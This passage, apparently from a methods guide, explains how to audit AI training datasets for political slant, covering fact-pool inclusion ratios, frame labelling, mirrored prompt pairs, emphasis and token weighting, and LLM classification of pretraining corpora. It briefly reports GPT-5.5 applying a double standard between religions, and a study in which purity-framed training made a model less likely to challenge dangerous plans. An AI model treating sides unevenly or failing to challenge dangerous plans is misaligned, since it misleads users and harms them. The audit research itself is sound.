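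Labelling errors usually make a slant look smaller. If labellers put 10% of each side's tax findings on the wrong side, a dataset with 75% "favourable" findings would appear to have 70%. The auditor can also run the comparison separately with the left-leaning and right-leaning labellers' answers. If both versions show a tilt in the same direction, the result depends less on which labellers were right about individual facts.

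### Matching and counting

The auditor now checks which pool facts appear in the dataset. A program can do much of this. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) trained a model to decide whether a political claim states a given piece of evidence or leaves it out, and its F1 score was 91.6%. But another language model supplied most of the answers treated as correct, and people agreed with only 88% of its answers in a sample of 50.

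A sentence taken out of its answer may not contain enough information to match it to a fact in the pool. For example, "The cut paid for itself" could refer to any of several tax cuts. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that fact-checkers treat missing context as important only if adding it would change the verdict. Similarly, an auditor could add context whenever it would change which pool fact the sentence matches.

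For the tax dataset, the counts are:

| Findings in the pool | In the dataset | Left out | Inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For lower taxes (200) | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Against lower taxes (200) | 50 | 150 | 25% |

The inclusion ratio is 75% divided by 25%, or 3, so a finding for lower taxes was three times as likely to be included. The odds ratio compares included with omitted findings on each side: (150/50) ÷ (50/150) = 9. The odds ratio is useful when a dataset contains most of the pool. If a dataset had 90% of one side's findings and 70% of the other's, the inclusion ratio would be only 1.3, even though the developer omitted the second side's findings three times as often. The odds ratio would be 3.9.

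Chance alone could produce some imbalance. If the developer had drawn 200 of the 400 findings at random, the number favouring lower taxes would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a fixed pool without putting anything back. For n draws from N facts, K of which favour lower taxes:

mean = n·K/N = 200 × 200/400 = 100

variance = n·(K/N)·(1 − K/N)·(N − n)/(N − 1) = 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 200/399 ≈ 25

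The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 5. A random draw would contain between 90 and 110 findings for lower taxes about 95% of the time. The actual 150 is ten standard deviations above the mean, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This calculation treats every finding as a separate draw, but developers often take several from one report. Suppose the 400 findings came from 40 reports with ten findings each, 20 reports on each side, and the developer picked 20 whole reports at random. The standard deviation would then be about 16 findings, and 150 would be only about three standard deviations from the mean. That is still strong evidence, but a smaller tilt could easily be indistinguishable from chance. The auditor should record the source of every fact in the pool and, where facts come in groups, test the groups rather than individual facts.

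### Missed matches and lopsided pools

Suppose the matching program finds only 80% of the pool facts that are in the dataset. It then counts 120 and 40 instead of 150 and 50. The inclusion ratio is still 3, but the odds ratio falls from 9 to 6 and the selection score from 0.5 to 0.4.

Errors that differ between the sides are worse, because they can make a balanced dataset look slanted. Suppose a dataset contains 100 findings for lower taxes and 100 against. If the program finds 90 of the first group but only 70 of the second, perhaps because the second uses more technical language, the result is about 1.6 standard deviations from an even split and looks like a mild slant. Jaradat and colleagues warn that their own pipeline can go wrong in this way, treating a fact as omitted when the article states it in different words.

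False matches usually make a slant look smaller than it is. If the program wrongly marks 10% of the absent findings as present, the counts for the tax dataset become 155 and 65, and the inclusion ratio falls to 2.4.

The auditor can correct for both kinds of error by checking a sample of each side's facts by hand. Let *s* be the share of present facts that the program finds, *f* the share of absent facts that it wrongly matches, *N* the number of pool facts on that side and *m* the number of matches. Then

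corrected count = (m − f·N) / (s − f)

With 155 matches, this gives (155 − 0.1 × 200) / (1 − 0.1) = 150, the true number.

An incomplete pool does little harm if its gaps are random. Suppose the auditor found all 200 findings for lower taxes but only a random 100 of the 200 against. About 25 of the dataset's 50 opposing findings would be among those 100, so the estimated share of opposing findings included in the dataset would still be about 25%.

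But the gaps are unlikely to be random, because famous findings are easier for both the auditor and the developer to find. If the auditor's 100 opposing findings were the best-known ones and included all 50 in the dataset, the inclusion rate would be 50% and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. In the worst case, the auditor builds the pool from the same website that the developer copied, so every fact in the pool is also in the dataset and the measured slant is zero.

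Matching in the other direction, by looking for each of the dataset's pairs in the pool, can reveal some of these problems. With the random half-pool, about 25 of the dataset's 50 opposing pairs would have no match, compared with none of the other 150, so the auditor would know where the pool was incomplete. With the pool of famous findings or the copied website, every pair would have a match, so nothing would look wrong. The auditor's best protection is to use sources that the developer didn't. Even a complete pool is only one possible reference, and the two sides may reject it.

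### Official figures as a ready-made pool

For some subjects, there is a pool of facts that no advocate compiled. For example, the US government publishes the unemployment rate every month, regardless of which party it hurts. Larcinese and colleagues used such figures to study what 101 newspapers chose to report between 1996 and 2005.

They searched news archives by keyword for stories on unemployment, inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit, and worked out what share of each newspaper's stories dealt with each subject. In one check of the unemployment search, 203 of 229 hits were relevant. They then estimated how each newspaper's coverage changed with the economy under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. In simplified form, the equation for unemployment is

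share of stories = α + β·U + γ·D + δ·(U × D)

where U is the unemployment rate and D is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 under a Republican. When unemployment rises by one percentage point, the share rises by β under a Republican and by β + δ under a Democrat. A negative δ therefore means that the newspaper reacts less to high unemployment when a Democrat is president.

For the *Fresno Bee*, δ was −0.87. When unemployment rose by one point, the paper gave it almost 0.9 percentage points less of its coverage under Clinton than under Bush. That is a large difference, because unemployment averaged 1.35% of the paper's coverage. Most newspapers had a δ much closer to zero, including the *New York Times* at −0.075.

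The differences were related to which candidates the newspapers endorsed. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, the papers most inclined to endorse Democrats ran about 7% more unemployment stories under Bush than under Clinton, and those most inclined to endorse Republicans ran about 10% fewer. Coverage of the trade deficit showed a similar but less reliable pattern. Coverage of the budget deficit was related to how a newspaper's readers voted, not its endorsements, and coverage of inflation had no detectable partisan pattern.

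These results compare newspapers with one another. Larcinese and colleagues don't say which papers were neutral, because the period covers only two presidents and other news could have displaced economic stories more under one of them. They note that data covering many presidents could support an absolute measure. A finetuning dataset on economic history might well cover that many, and its auditor could take every monthly unemployment figure as the pool and test whether the dataset mentions bad months more often under one party's presidents.

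### Using other sources as the pool

Where there is no official record, the auditor can compare sources that cover the same subject. Wang and colleagues' Media Bias Detector does this for ten news publishers. A language model sorts their articles into categories such as politics, topics such as the 2024 election and subtopics such as the presidential race. Users can then see, for instance, which publishers wrote more about Joe Biden's age than Donald Trump's, or how much each discussed inflation compared with wages. Wang and colleagues say nobody knows how much attention a subject should get, so they look for differences between publishers and changes over time.

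An auditor could count the pairs on each subtopic in several tax datasets and might find, for example, that one has 40 on the cost of complying with tax law and three on inequality. This first check takes little work and needs no verified facts. But it would miss a dataset that covered every subtopic in the usual proportions and still included three findings that support lower taxes for every one that weighs against them.

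Liu and colleagues compared sources at a finer level, using the events each article reports. Given the events in one article, their model predicted whether it came from a left- or right-leaning outlet with an F1 score of 64%. The score rose to 89% when the model could compare articles on the same story. Some of the gain may come from the study's design, because the articles on each story came from opposing sides, so a clue about one was also a clue about another. But in a separate set of 50 articles, removing the events that people had marked as partisan made the predictions worse than removing the same number of random events did. More than 95% of the partisan events appeared on only one side, so facts that only one side reports are a good place to start looking.

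Counting omissions without considering which side they help is much less informative. Jaradat and colleagues ran their full pipeline on 2,453 events and counted the important statements missing from each outlet's articles. The counts correlated at only about 0.3 with two sets of ratings of the outlets' bias, and neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level. An article can lack important statements because it is slanted or because it is short.

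*Latent Causal Void* (2026) presents a misinformation detector that writes out the missing fact as a sentence, whereas most earlier systems recorded only a label or a type of edit. An auditor can check whether the sentence is true, then search the dataset to see whether the fact is missing.

### Facts without a clear side and facts that belong together

Many facts help neither side. About two thirds of the events Zou and colleagues labelled in news articles were neutral. Other facts can serve both sides. When Texas banned most abortions in 2021, the conservative *National Review* and the left-leaning *Guardian* both quoted Governor Greg Abbott on saving unborn children, the first to support the law and the second for balance. In the tax debate, one side might cite the large share of income tax that high earners pay as proof that they pay enough, and the other as proof of how unequal incomes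 are.

The auditor should leave neutral facts out of the inclusion ratio but keep them in the pool, because they can show how a slant came about. Suppose the pool also held 100 neutral findings. If the dataset included 75 of them, the developer apparently included most findings but dropped those against lower taxes. If it included only 25, the developer apparently left out most findings but kept those in favour of lower taxes. This assumes that the developer would otherwise have chosen neutral and partisan findings at similar rates.

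Facts that matter only in combination are harder to handle. Suppose tax revenue rose by 4% in the year after a tax cut, while prices rose by 6%. The inflation figure alone favors neither side, but together the two figures show that revenue fell in real terms. A dataset could include the revenue figure and omit the inflation figure without changing its inclusion ratio. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text into separate claims can preserve the truth of each one and still lose what the text as a whole implies.

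Tang and colleagues built a system to find such half-truths. It separates the evidence stated in a claim from the evidence left out, and infers the conclusion the claim suggests. It then lists the assumptions behind that conclusion, checks whether the conclusion would still hold if each were false, and looks for omitted evidence about the assumptions it depends on. One test claim was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher". An existing fact-checking system rated it true. The new system added that electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president and changed the rating to half-true.

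The addition raised the existing system's F1 score for half-truths from 44.4% to 60.5% on 2,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had checked. The combined system found two thirds of the half-truths, up from 38%, but only 55% of the claims it labelled half-true were half-true. Its task was also easier than an auditor's would be, because the omitted evidence came from articles that PolitiFact's journalists had already written.

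A fact pool can deal with some combinations of facts if the auditor records which facts qualify which. For each included finding with a known qualification, the auditor checks whether the dataset also includes the qualification. If the dataset includes qualifications for 80% of such findings against lower taxes but only 30% of those in favour, it is slanted even if it includes findings from both sides at equal rates. A separate count of the qualifications that appear in the same answer as the finding is also useful, because a model trained on the two in different answers may not connect them.

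### When narrow coverage has a good reason

A dataset can be narrow for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. One made for accountants would explain filing rules and skip the debate about economic growth. A developer might also leave out old findings, weak studies, research on other countries or text it has no licence to use.

The auditor can test such an explanation by applying the developer's rule to the pool. Suppose the developer says the tax dataset covers only findings published since 2015, and the pool contains 180 findings for lower taxes and 60 against from those years. If the dataset includes 150 of the 180 and 50 of the 60, both inclusion rates are 83% and the rule accounts for the whole imbalance. If the dataset also contained older findings, nearly all favouring lower taxes, the developer would not have applied the rule evenly.

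An imbalance remains even when a selection rule explains it. If a tax dataset starts in 2015, and that date excludes 140 findings on one side and 20 on the other, the auditor can still ask why it starts then. The auditor should ask for the selection rules before running the comparison, because a developer who already knew the result could probably find a rule to explain it among the many possible cut-offs by date, country, journal and method.

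## Measuring framing and emphasis

A dataset can include both sides' findings at equal rates and still be slanted. Suppose two developers each write one question-answer pair for every finding in the same pool of 200 verified findings on tax, 100 for lower taxes and 100 against. Both datasets have a selection score of zero because they include every finding in the pool. But one developer may have described most of the findings in terms of growth and the other in terms of fairness, or one may have given one side's findings twice as much space as the other side's. An auditor can only find these differences by measuring framing and emphasis directly.

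### One finding in two frames

Much of the research on framing starts from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993). A writer frames an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, to promote a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not do all four, and many sentences in a text do none of them.

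Now take an invented tax finding. A government cut its top rate of income tax from 40% to 35%. The income taxed at that rate then grew by 2%, and the revenue from it fell by 11%. One dataset might report this in an efficiency frame:

> High tax rates can discourage people from earning more. After the cut from 40% to 35%, income taxed at the top rate grew by 2%. Revenue from that rate fell by 11%.

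The other might use a fairness frame:

> Tax cuts for high earners can leave others to pay more. After the cut from 40% to 35%, revenue from the top rate fell by 11%. Income taxed at that rate grew by 2%.

Both answers would pass a fact-check and count as the same finding in a fact pool. But they open with different sentences and give the figures in a different order, which is enough to suggest different answers to Entman's four questions.

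| | Efficiency frame | Fairness frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People earn less than they could | Other taxpayers may have to pay more |
| Cause | High tax rates | Tax cuts for high earners |
| Moral judgement (implied) | Taxes should not penalise effort | High earners should pay their share |
| Remedy (implied) | A lower top rate | A higher top rate |

Framing of this kind can change people's decisions. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. The nearest evidence on language models is the food-safety test by Graham and colleagues, in which answers rewritten in terms of purity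 made a model less likely to challenge dangerous plans.

Entman also distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the dominant frame. The efficiency answer mentions the lost revenue, but only as a cost of solving the problem it opened with. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume an answer is balanced just because it contains a fact from each side.

### Turning frames into labels

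To count frames, researchers need a list of them and people who can apply it consistently. For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) had nineteen undergraduates label thousands of articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 American newspapers. They used 15 categories broad enough to fit any policy issue, including economic, morality, fairness and equality, legality, health and safety, and "other". The students marked every category they found in an article, highlighted the words that signalled it, and chose one category as the article's primary frame. Card and colleagues removed each article's source, author and date to keep the students from guessing the frame from the newspaper.

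The students often disagreed about which words expressed a frame. Chance-corrected agreement on the highlighted passages ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. Card and colleagues consider this measure too harsh, because it lowers the score when two people highlight the same sentence but start or stop at different words. But students also disagreed about which frame a passage used. Two who read a 2006 editorial on immigration marked exactly the same passages as economic, but one labelled the opening paragraph as policy and the other as public opinion.

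Agreement on an article's primary frame was much higher, especially after discussion. Card and colleagues had two pairs of students settle the same disagreements, and the pairs' final labels agreed at 0.78. The second pair could see the first pair's original choices, which probably raised the agreement. The students also differed in how many frames they saw, from an average of 2.0 per article for one student to 3.7 for another. If one person labels the audited dataset and another labels the reference, a difference between the two people can look like a difference between the datasets. Each annotator should therefore label examples from both, without knowing which dataset each example came from.

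In 2023 the organisers of SemEval, a yearly competition in language processing, asked teams to detect frames in online news in several languages (*Generalizability of Media Frames*, 2025). Programs have improved since, but their performance still depends heavily on the list of frames, and they do well when it contains a few clearly different ones. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026) used five labels (threat, economic, neutral, humanitarian and diplomacy) for Reddit posts about North Korea and three other countries. On 500 posts, an LLM annotator matched the human consensus 85% of the time, with an agreement score of 0.79, compared with 0.75 between the human annotators. Most of its errors were on posts that combined several frames with no clear main one.

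Frames are harder to label when the list is longer. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) reports that a model finetuned on the Media Frames Corpus picked the right primary frame for 67% of its test articles. On Portuguese news the figure fell to 53%, and the model was particularly weak on morality, fairness and equality, and quality of life. That is a bad sign for an audit of tax data, because much of the argument about tax is about fairness. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), agreement between two trained people ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 across seven frames in news about an epidemic, after a second round of labelling. Agreement between one of them and a Llama model given no training examples was only 0.24 to 0.75. More recent models still struggle with fine distinctions. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports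 an F1 score of 0.31 for GPT-5.2 on temporal frames in English and German news, compared with 0.44 for a much smaller model finetuned for the task.

General-purpose lists are also too coarse for a dataset about one subject. Both invented answers about the top tax rate would probably count as "economic", since that category covers all costs, benefits and financial implications. An auditor of tax data needs a list made for tax, perhaps with categories for efficiency, fairness, public finances, simplicity and personal freedom. Ideally, the auditor writes the list before reading the dataset and has two people with different politics try it on a sample.

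### Frame, topic and stance

A text's topic is what it is about, its stance is the side it takes, and its frame is the set of considerations it uses. Three arguments about the estate tax show the difference:

- "It taxes money on which the family has already paid tax."
- "It stops large fortunes from passing to heirs untaxed."
- "It raises little money for the trouble it causes."

Texts on the same topic can vary independently in frame and stance. For example, two statements about a tax might both focus on fairness, with one opposing the tax and the other supporting it, while a third opposes it in a different frame. Card and colleagues make the same point about same-sex marriage, which supporters and opponents may each want the public to see as an issue of law, politics or ethics.

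Programs meant to measure framing often measure topic or sentiment instead, partly because researchers have built them that way. Many systems have looked for frames with topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. According to *Generalizability of Media Frames*, the results are usually specific to the texts that produced them. Other researchers have treated framing as a kind of sentiment analysis and reduced it to positive or negative. A program trained on articles about smoking could also do well on the "health and safety" frame just by detecting the word "cancer", and would then fail on a health argument about housing.

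People find the boundaries hard to judge too. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people separately labelled 153 items for stance and for sentiment (positive, neutral or negative). Their agreement was 0.48 on stance and only 0.37 on sentiment. A third person then settled the stance disagreements by applying the written rules strictly, and an LLM annotator's agreement with the resulting labels was 0.89. The model evidently followed the rules well, but two careful readers had found them hard to apply. The model also undercounted blame by about 17%. If an annotator missed more blame on one side of a dispute than on the other, the error would look like slant.

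An auditor can check whether an annotator confuses framing with topic or stance by having it label eight short texts that cover every combination of two topics, two stances and two frames. If the frame label changes when only the topic or the stance has changed, the annotator is not measuring framing.

### Comparing frames across datasets

Suppose an auditor labels the 200 answers in the audited dataset and the 200 answers to the same findings in a reference dataset:

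| Frame | Audited dataset | Reference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Fairness | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| Other | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

The audited dataset uses the efficiency frame 20 percentage points more often. Because both datasets cover the same findings, the auditor can also compare them finding by finding. Say 50 findings have a fairness frame in the reference and an efficiency frame in the audited dataset, and 10 have the reverse. If each of these 60 switches were equally likely to go either way, the auditor would expect about 30 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √60 ÷ 2, or 3.9. The 50 switches to efficiency are more than five standard deviations above the expected 30.

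As with a fact pool, labelling errors shrink the gap. If the annotator mistakes a quarter of the efficiency answers for fairness and a quarter of the fairness answers for efficiency, the shares of efficiency answers become 50% and 40%, so the measured difference is half the real one. Current models make enough errors on long lists of frames that a small difference could easily vanish.

When the two datasets contain different findings, the auditor should compare frames within each topic and then average the results, as with partisan phrases. The auditor must also show that a frame favours one side. The efficiency frame, for example, doesn't always favour lower taxes, since a writer can use it to argue that a tax cut produced no growth.

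Labeling Entman's elements separately is therefore often more useful. For each answer, the auditor records who or what causes the problem, who suffers from it and what remedy the answer suggests, and then compares the two sides. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers about findings that support lower taxes mention someone whom high taxes hurt, such as a shop owner who can't afford to hire. If only 15 of the 100 answers on the other side mention someone whom tax cuts hurt, and the rest refer to "revenue effects", the dataset treats the two kinds of harm unevenly. Anyone can check these counts by reading the answers, without having to decide whether efficiency is a right-wing idea.

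### Mirrored pairs

Phan and colleagues give the most detailed list of slanting techniques. They describe 38, in seven categories that range from the selection of information to double standards of evidence, and note which side each technique helps. For example, a writer can say that one side "notes" things while the other "claims" them, or put one side's achievement before a "but" and its failure after. A writer can also blame people on one side by name and describe the other side's mistakes without saying who made them. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity itself, but when asked to criticise Islam, it attributed the harms to extremist movements and particular societies.

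In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) identified 38 types of bias after working through 26,464 sentences. They argue for labelling techniques because people disagree so much about political direction. In a 2018 British poll, 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. An auditor who labels techniques still has to work out which side each one helps, but can point to the words that use it.

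Phan and colleagues applied their list to pairs of prompts. They chose 50 pairs of subjects with roughly matching roles on the left and right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or regulation and deregulation. For each pair, they asked a model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong in turn, using five forms of request. This produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model, and GPT-5.5 judged them in two ways.

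For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers together and rates their rhetoric as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. Phan and colleagues turn the averages into percentages, where higher is better. They use two scores because a model can score well on either one without being even-handed and useful. A model that hedges everything will have even rhetoric but won't help anyone, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks will be helpful but may still manipulate readers in both directions.

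| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row shows the effect of training the small Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts, with rewards for even-handed and helpful answers. Written instructions had a smaller effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its Sentiment Consistency rose to 50.8% but its Helpfulness Consistency fell to 52.4%.

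The scores depend on the wording of the request and on the judge. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% on Sentiment Consistency for requests to "argue" that something is good or bad, but 18% for requests to "tell me how" good or bad it is. The trained model stays first with other judges, but the order of the other models changes, although Phan and colleagues say the ranking stays the same. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Grok 4.3 moves from last to third among the six commercial models they compared, and GPT-5.5 moves from third to last.

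Neither score measures slant as it stands. Sentiment Consistency measures how much two answers differ but not which side they favour, so a model that favoured the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half would score as badly as one that always favoured the left. Helpfulness Consistency, despite its name, measures average helpfulness. If partial help counts for half, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both. An auditor should also record which side each difference favours.

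To use this method on a dataset, the auditor can pair findings instead of prompts. The auditor matches each finding that supports lower taxes with a similarly strong finding against them, such as one from a study of the same size and design with equally uncertain results. Before seeing the answers, people with different politics should confirm that the two findings deserve the same treatment. A judge then compares the two answers, in random order, and records which finding is treated more favourably. Suppose that in 40 pairs the judge favours the answer for lower taxes 22 times and the answer against 6 times, and finds 12 pairs even. The average tilt is (22 − 6) ÷ 40, or 0.4. If the judge had favoured each side 14 times, the same number of pairs would have been uneven, but the average tilt would have been zero.

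An auditor with access to the model that wrote the answers can reverse the result of a finding, so that revenue rises where it really fell, keep everything else the same, and have the model write a new answer under the original instructions. Any systematic difference in tone between the original and new answers then comes from the direction of the result. Because the reversed findings are false, the auditor must keep them out of the training data.

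Some subjects have no real opposite. Phan and colleagues, for example, pair empathy with logic, and systemic racism with rugged individualism. A fair writer would not describe the merits of systemic racism and rugged individualism in the same way, so some of the inconsistency in their scores may be justified. In a tax dataset, a question about how to claim an exemption has no opposite either. The auditor should leave such examples out of the comparison and report how many there were, or compare them with another dataset's answers to the same questions.

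### Counting emphasis

Emphasis is easier to measure than framing, because much of it can be counted. The auditor can start with the average number of words per finding on each side, then calculate each finding's position by dividing the number of words before it by the length of the answer. In the efficiency version of the invented answer, the fall in revenue comes after 25 of 32 words, at 0.78. In the fairness version, it comes after 18 of 34, at 0.53. Entman lists placement and repetition among the ways a text can make information more noticeable.

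Hedges are words that express doubt, such as "arguably" or "it seems that". Phan and colleagues consider it especially revealing when a text hedges the facts that are inconvenient for one side and states the convenient ones flatly. But some findings deserve more doubt than others, so the auditor needs to compare the dataset's hedging with that of the original studies. Suppose the studies hedged 40 of 100 findings against lower taxes and 35 of 100 in favour, while the dataset hedges 70 and 30. The dataset then hedges 30 more of the findings against lower taxes than the studies did, and 5 fewer of those in favour.

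Repetition and training weight matter as well. A developer may set the training program to use some examples more often than others. This isn't visible in the dataset, so the auditor has to ask for the training settings. The share of training that goes to findings for lower taxes is

Σ wᵢtᵢ (answers for lower taxes) ÷ Σ wᵢtᵢ (all answers)

where wᵢ is the number of times training uses answer i. To count by answers, the auditor sets every tᵢ to 1. To count by tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes one at a time, tᵢ is the number of tokens in the answer.

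The two counts can show slant in opposite directions. Suppose the 100 answers for lower taxes average 210 tokens and the 100 against average 90. The table gives the share that favours lower taxes, first when training uses every answer once and then when it uses each answer against lower taxes three times.

| Count | Every answer once | Answers against used three times |
|---|---|---|
| By answers | 50% | 25% |
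| By tokens | 70% | 44% |

When every answer is used once, the two sides have equal numbers of answers, but the side favouring lower taxes has more than twice as many tokens. The token count is closer to the training signal if the developer's program averages its errors over all the tokens in a batch, because long answers then have more influence. If the program averages within each answer first, every answer has equal weight and the answer count is closer. An auditor who doesn't know which method the developer used should report both counts.

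Length can also mislead, since a long answer may describe a finding in detail or spend three sentences on the finding's flaws. Counting the words that support a finding separately from those that question it solves most of this problem. Entman criticises researchers who simply add up positive and negative statements, since some stand out much more than others. The same problem applies to these measures, and no standard formula exists for combining a finding's position, length and hedges, so it is safer to report them side by side.

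### Definitions and surface cues

Labelers need a definition of bias, and the choice of definition can change their ratings. Wessel and colleagues randomly assigned participants different definitions of the same kinds of bias. Participants rated the "linguistic bias" of news articles at 3.77 on a six-point scale when the definition described biased word choice, 3.40 when it described grammar that hides who did what, and 2.97 when it described demeaning labels. Making a definition longer without changing its subject had little effect. For political bias, the choice between definitions based on slant, coverage and framing changed the average rating by at most 0.19 points.

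LLM annotators were more sensitive to the choice of political definition, which moved GPT-4o's average by up to 0.76 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by up to 0.40. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so it did not reveal this sensitivity. Agreement between the models did not show that they were right either. Their ratings of the articles correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other but at only 0.26 to 0.51 with people's ratings. Ratings of borderline articles generally depended most on the definition, which is a problem for auditing answers written to sound neutral.

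Wessel and colleagues recommend labelling with at least two definitions and reporting how far the results differ. In an audit, comparing the dataset with a reference gives some protection, because a stricter definition that lowers both scores by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. The difference can still change if one dataset uses loaded words and the other hides who is responsible, because each definition would then detect only one of the two.

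Models can also identify the right kind of bias for the wrong reason. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on passages in news articles that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. Two trained annotators looked for nine kinds of passage in 50 articles from the SemEval collection, and a third person settled the labels. One kind relies on an expert's standing instead of evidence, and another presents a one-sided series of bad news.

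With ten labelled articles as examples, the models were nearly as good as people at identifying which kinds an article contained. Their F1 scores were between 0.64 and 0.69, and the two annotators scored 0.745 against each other. But the models were poor at finding the passages responsible. The best scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

The models tended to over-report one-sided negativity and misuse of authority. On average, they reported the first in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the final labels, and the second in 30, compared with 19. Of the passages they marked for negativity that no annotator had marked for anything, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random stretches of text. In one article, all six models flagged a plain report of a death toll.

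Cues like these may be more common on one side of a dispute. Accurate findings about the harm of cutting public services will mention poverty and illness more often than accurate findings about investment, and a model that reacts to negative words would rate the first group as more manipulative. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the annotator to quote the passage behind each label and having people check a sample of those quotes from each side. More detailed instructions might also help. Fettach and De Bie gave the models only a one-line definition of each kind of passage, while the human annotators worked from a full codebook with examples and rules for telling similar cases apart.

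## Classifying whole corpora with language models

Fact pools and frame counts work well for a few hundred answers on one issue, but a pretraining corpus covers many issues and is too large for anyone to read. Dolma, the main pretraining dataset of the open model OLMo 2, takes up 22.4 terabytes. An auditor can instead draw a random sample of its documents, have an LLM label each one as left, right or neutral, and count the labels.

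Drawing the sample is easy with reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the files. The program keeps the first k documents, and each later document, the nth, has probability k/n of replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. With 300,000 documents, the margin of error on a share of about 4% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

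### Left and right in six open datasets

A team of researchers labelled samples from six datasets in this way in 2025, then revised and extended the work in 2026. Four of the datasets are for pretraining: Dolma, RefinedWeb, the Pile, and Dolmino, a smaller set used late in OLMo 2's pretraining. The other two are for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. One contains example answers, and the other pairs of a better and a worse answer.

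The prompt described the annotator as an expert in political media bias and asked for one number: 1 for left, 2 for neutral or 3 for right. The annotator had to consider partisan terms, the positions expressed and how one-sided the framing was, using only the text itself. The team chose a model and a prompt by testing five prompts on three large models, using 900 news articles that people had already rated for slant. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly labeling 75% of the full set of 4,434 rated articles.

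In all six datasets, documents labelled left outnumbered those labelled right, at ratios from 2.3:1 to about 12:1. For the revision, the team labelled the data of the newer OLMo 3 with two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and found smaller ratios.

| Dataset | OLMo 2: left | OLMo 2: right | Ratio | OLMo 3: left | OLMo 3: right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining (Dolma) | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
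| Late pretraining (Dolmino) | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 | 2.3% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Better and worse answers | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 | 1.9% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data has less political content than the pretraining data, but what it has is more lopsided. An auditor of answer pairs should label the better and worse answers separately, because training pushes the model towards one and away from the other.

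The team also grouped the political documents by topic. Documents labelled left and right both covered the federal government, climate change and relations with China. Those labelled left dealt more with the rights of racial and sexual minorities, renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality. Those labelled right dealt more with markets, taxation, Christianity, gun laws and policing. Some topics in the post-training data consist of words such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", which seem to come from refusals of offensive requests. Whether such refusals lean left depends on the reference.

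### Comparing the data with the models

The team then compared the data with the models trained on it, using eight policy issues such as a larger welfare state and stricter limits on migration. For each issue, an LLM annotator counted the documents in support (S) and in opposition (O), which gave a stance score:

(S − O) / (S + O)

To measure a model's stance, the team put each policy statement to it 2,160 times, using six wordings, 12 sets of instructions and 30 repeats. Over seven pairs of model and dataset, the correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's averaged 0.87, or 0.88 in the revision.

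These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because each rests on only eight points. The team worded four of the policies so that support is left-leaning and four so that support is right-leaning. In OLMo 2's Dolma, the first four score between 0.23 and 0.60 and the other four between −0.15 and −0.56, so the data leans left on all eight. Any model that also leans left on all eight will have positive and negative scores on the same policies as the data, and this alone produces a high correlation.

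The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile also correlate with those in Dolma and Dolmino at 0.97 to 0.99, so a model's stances would match a dataset it had never seen about as well as its own training data. The team says the correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model. The experiments by Graham and colleagues and by Waight and colleagues are much better evidence of cause because they did change the data.

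### When labelling errors look like slant

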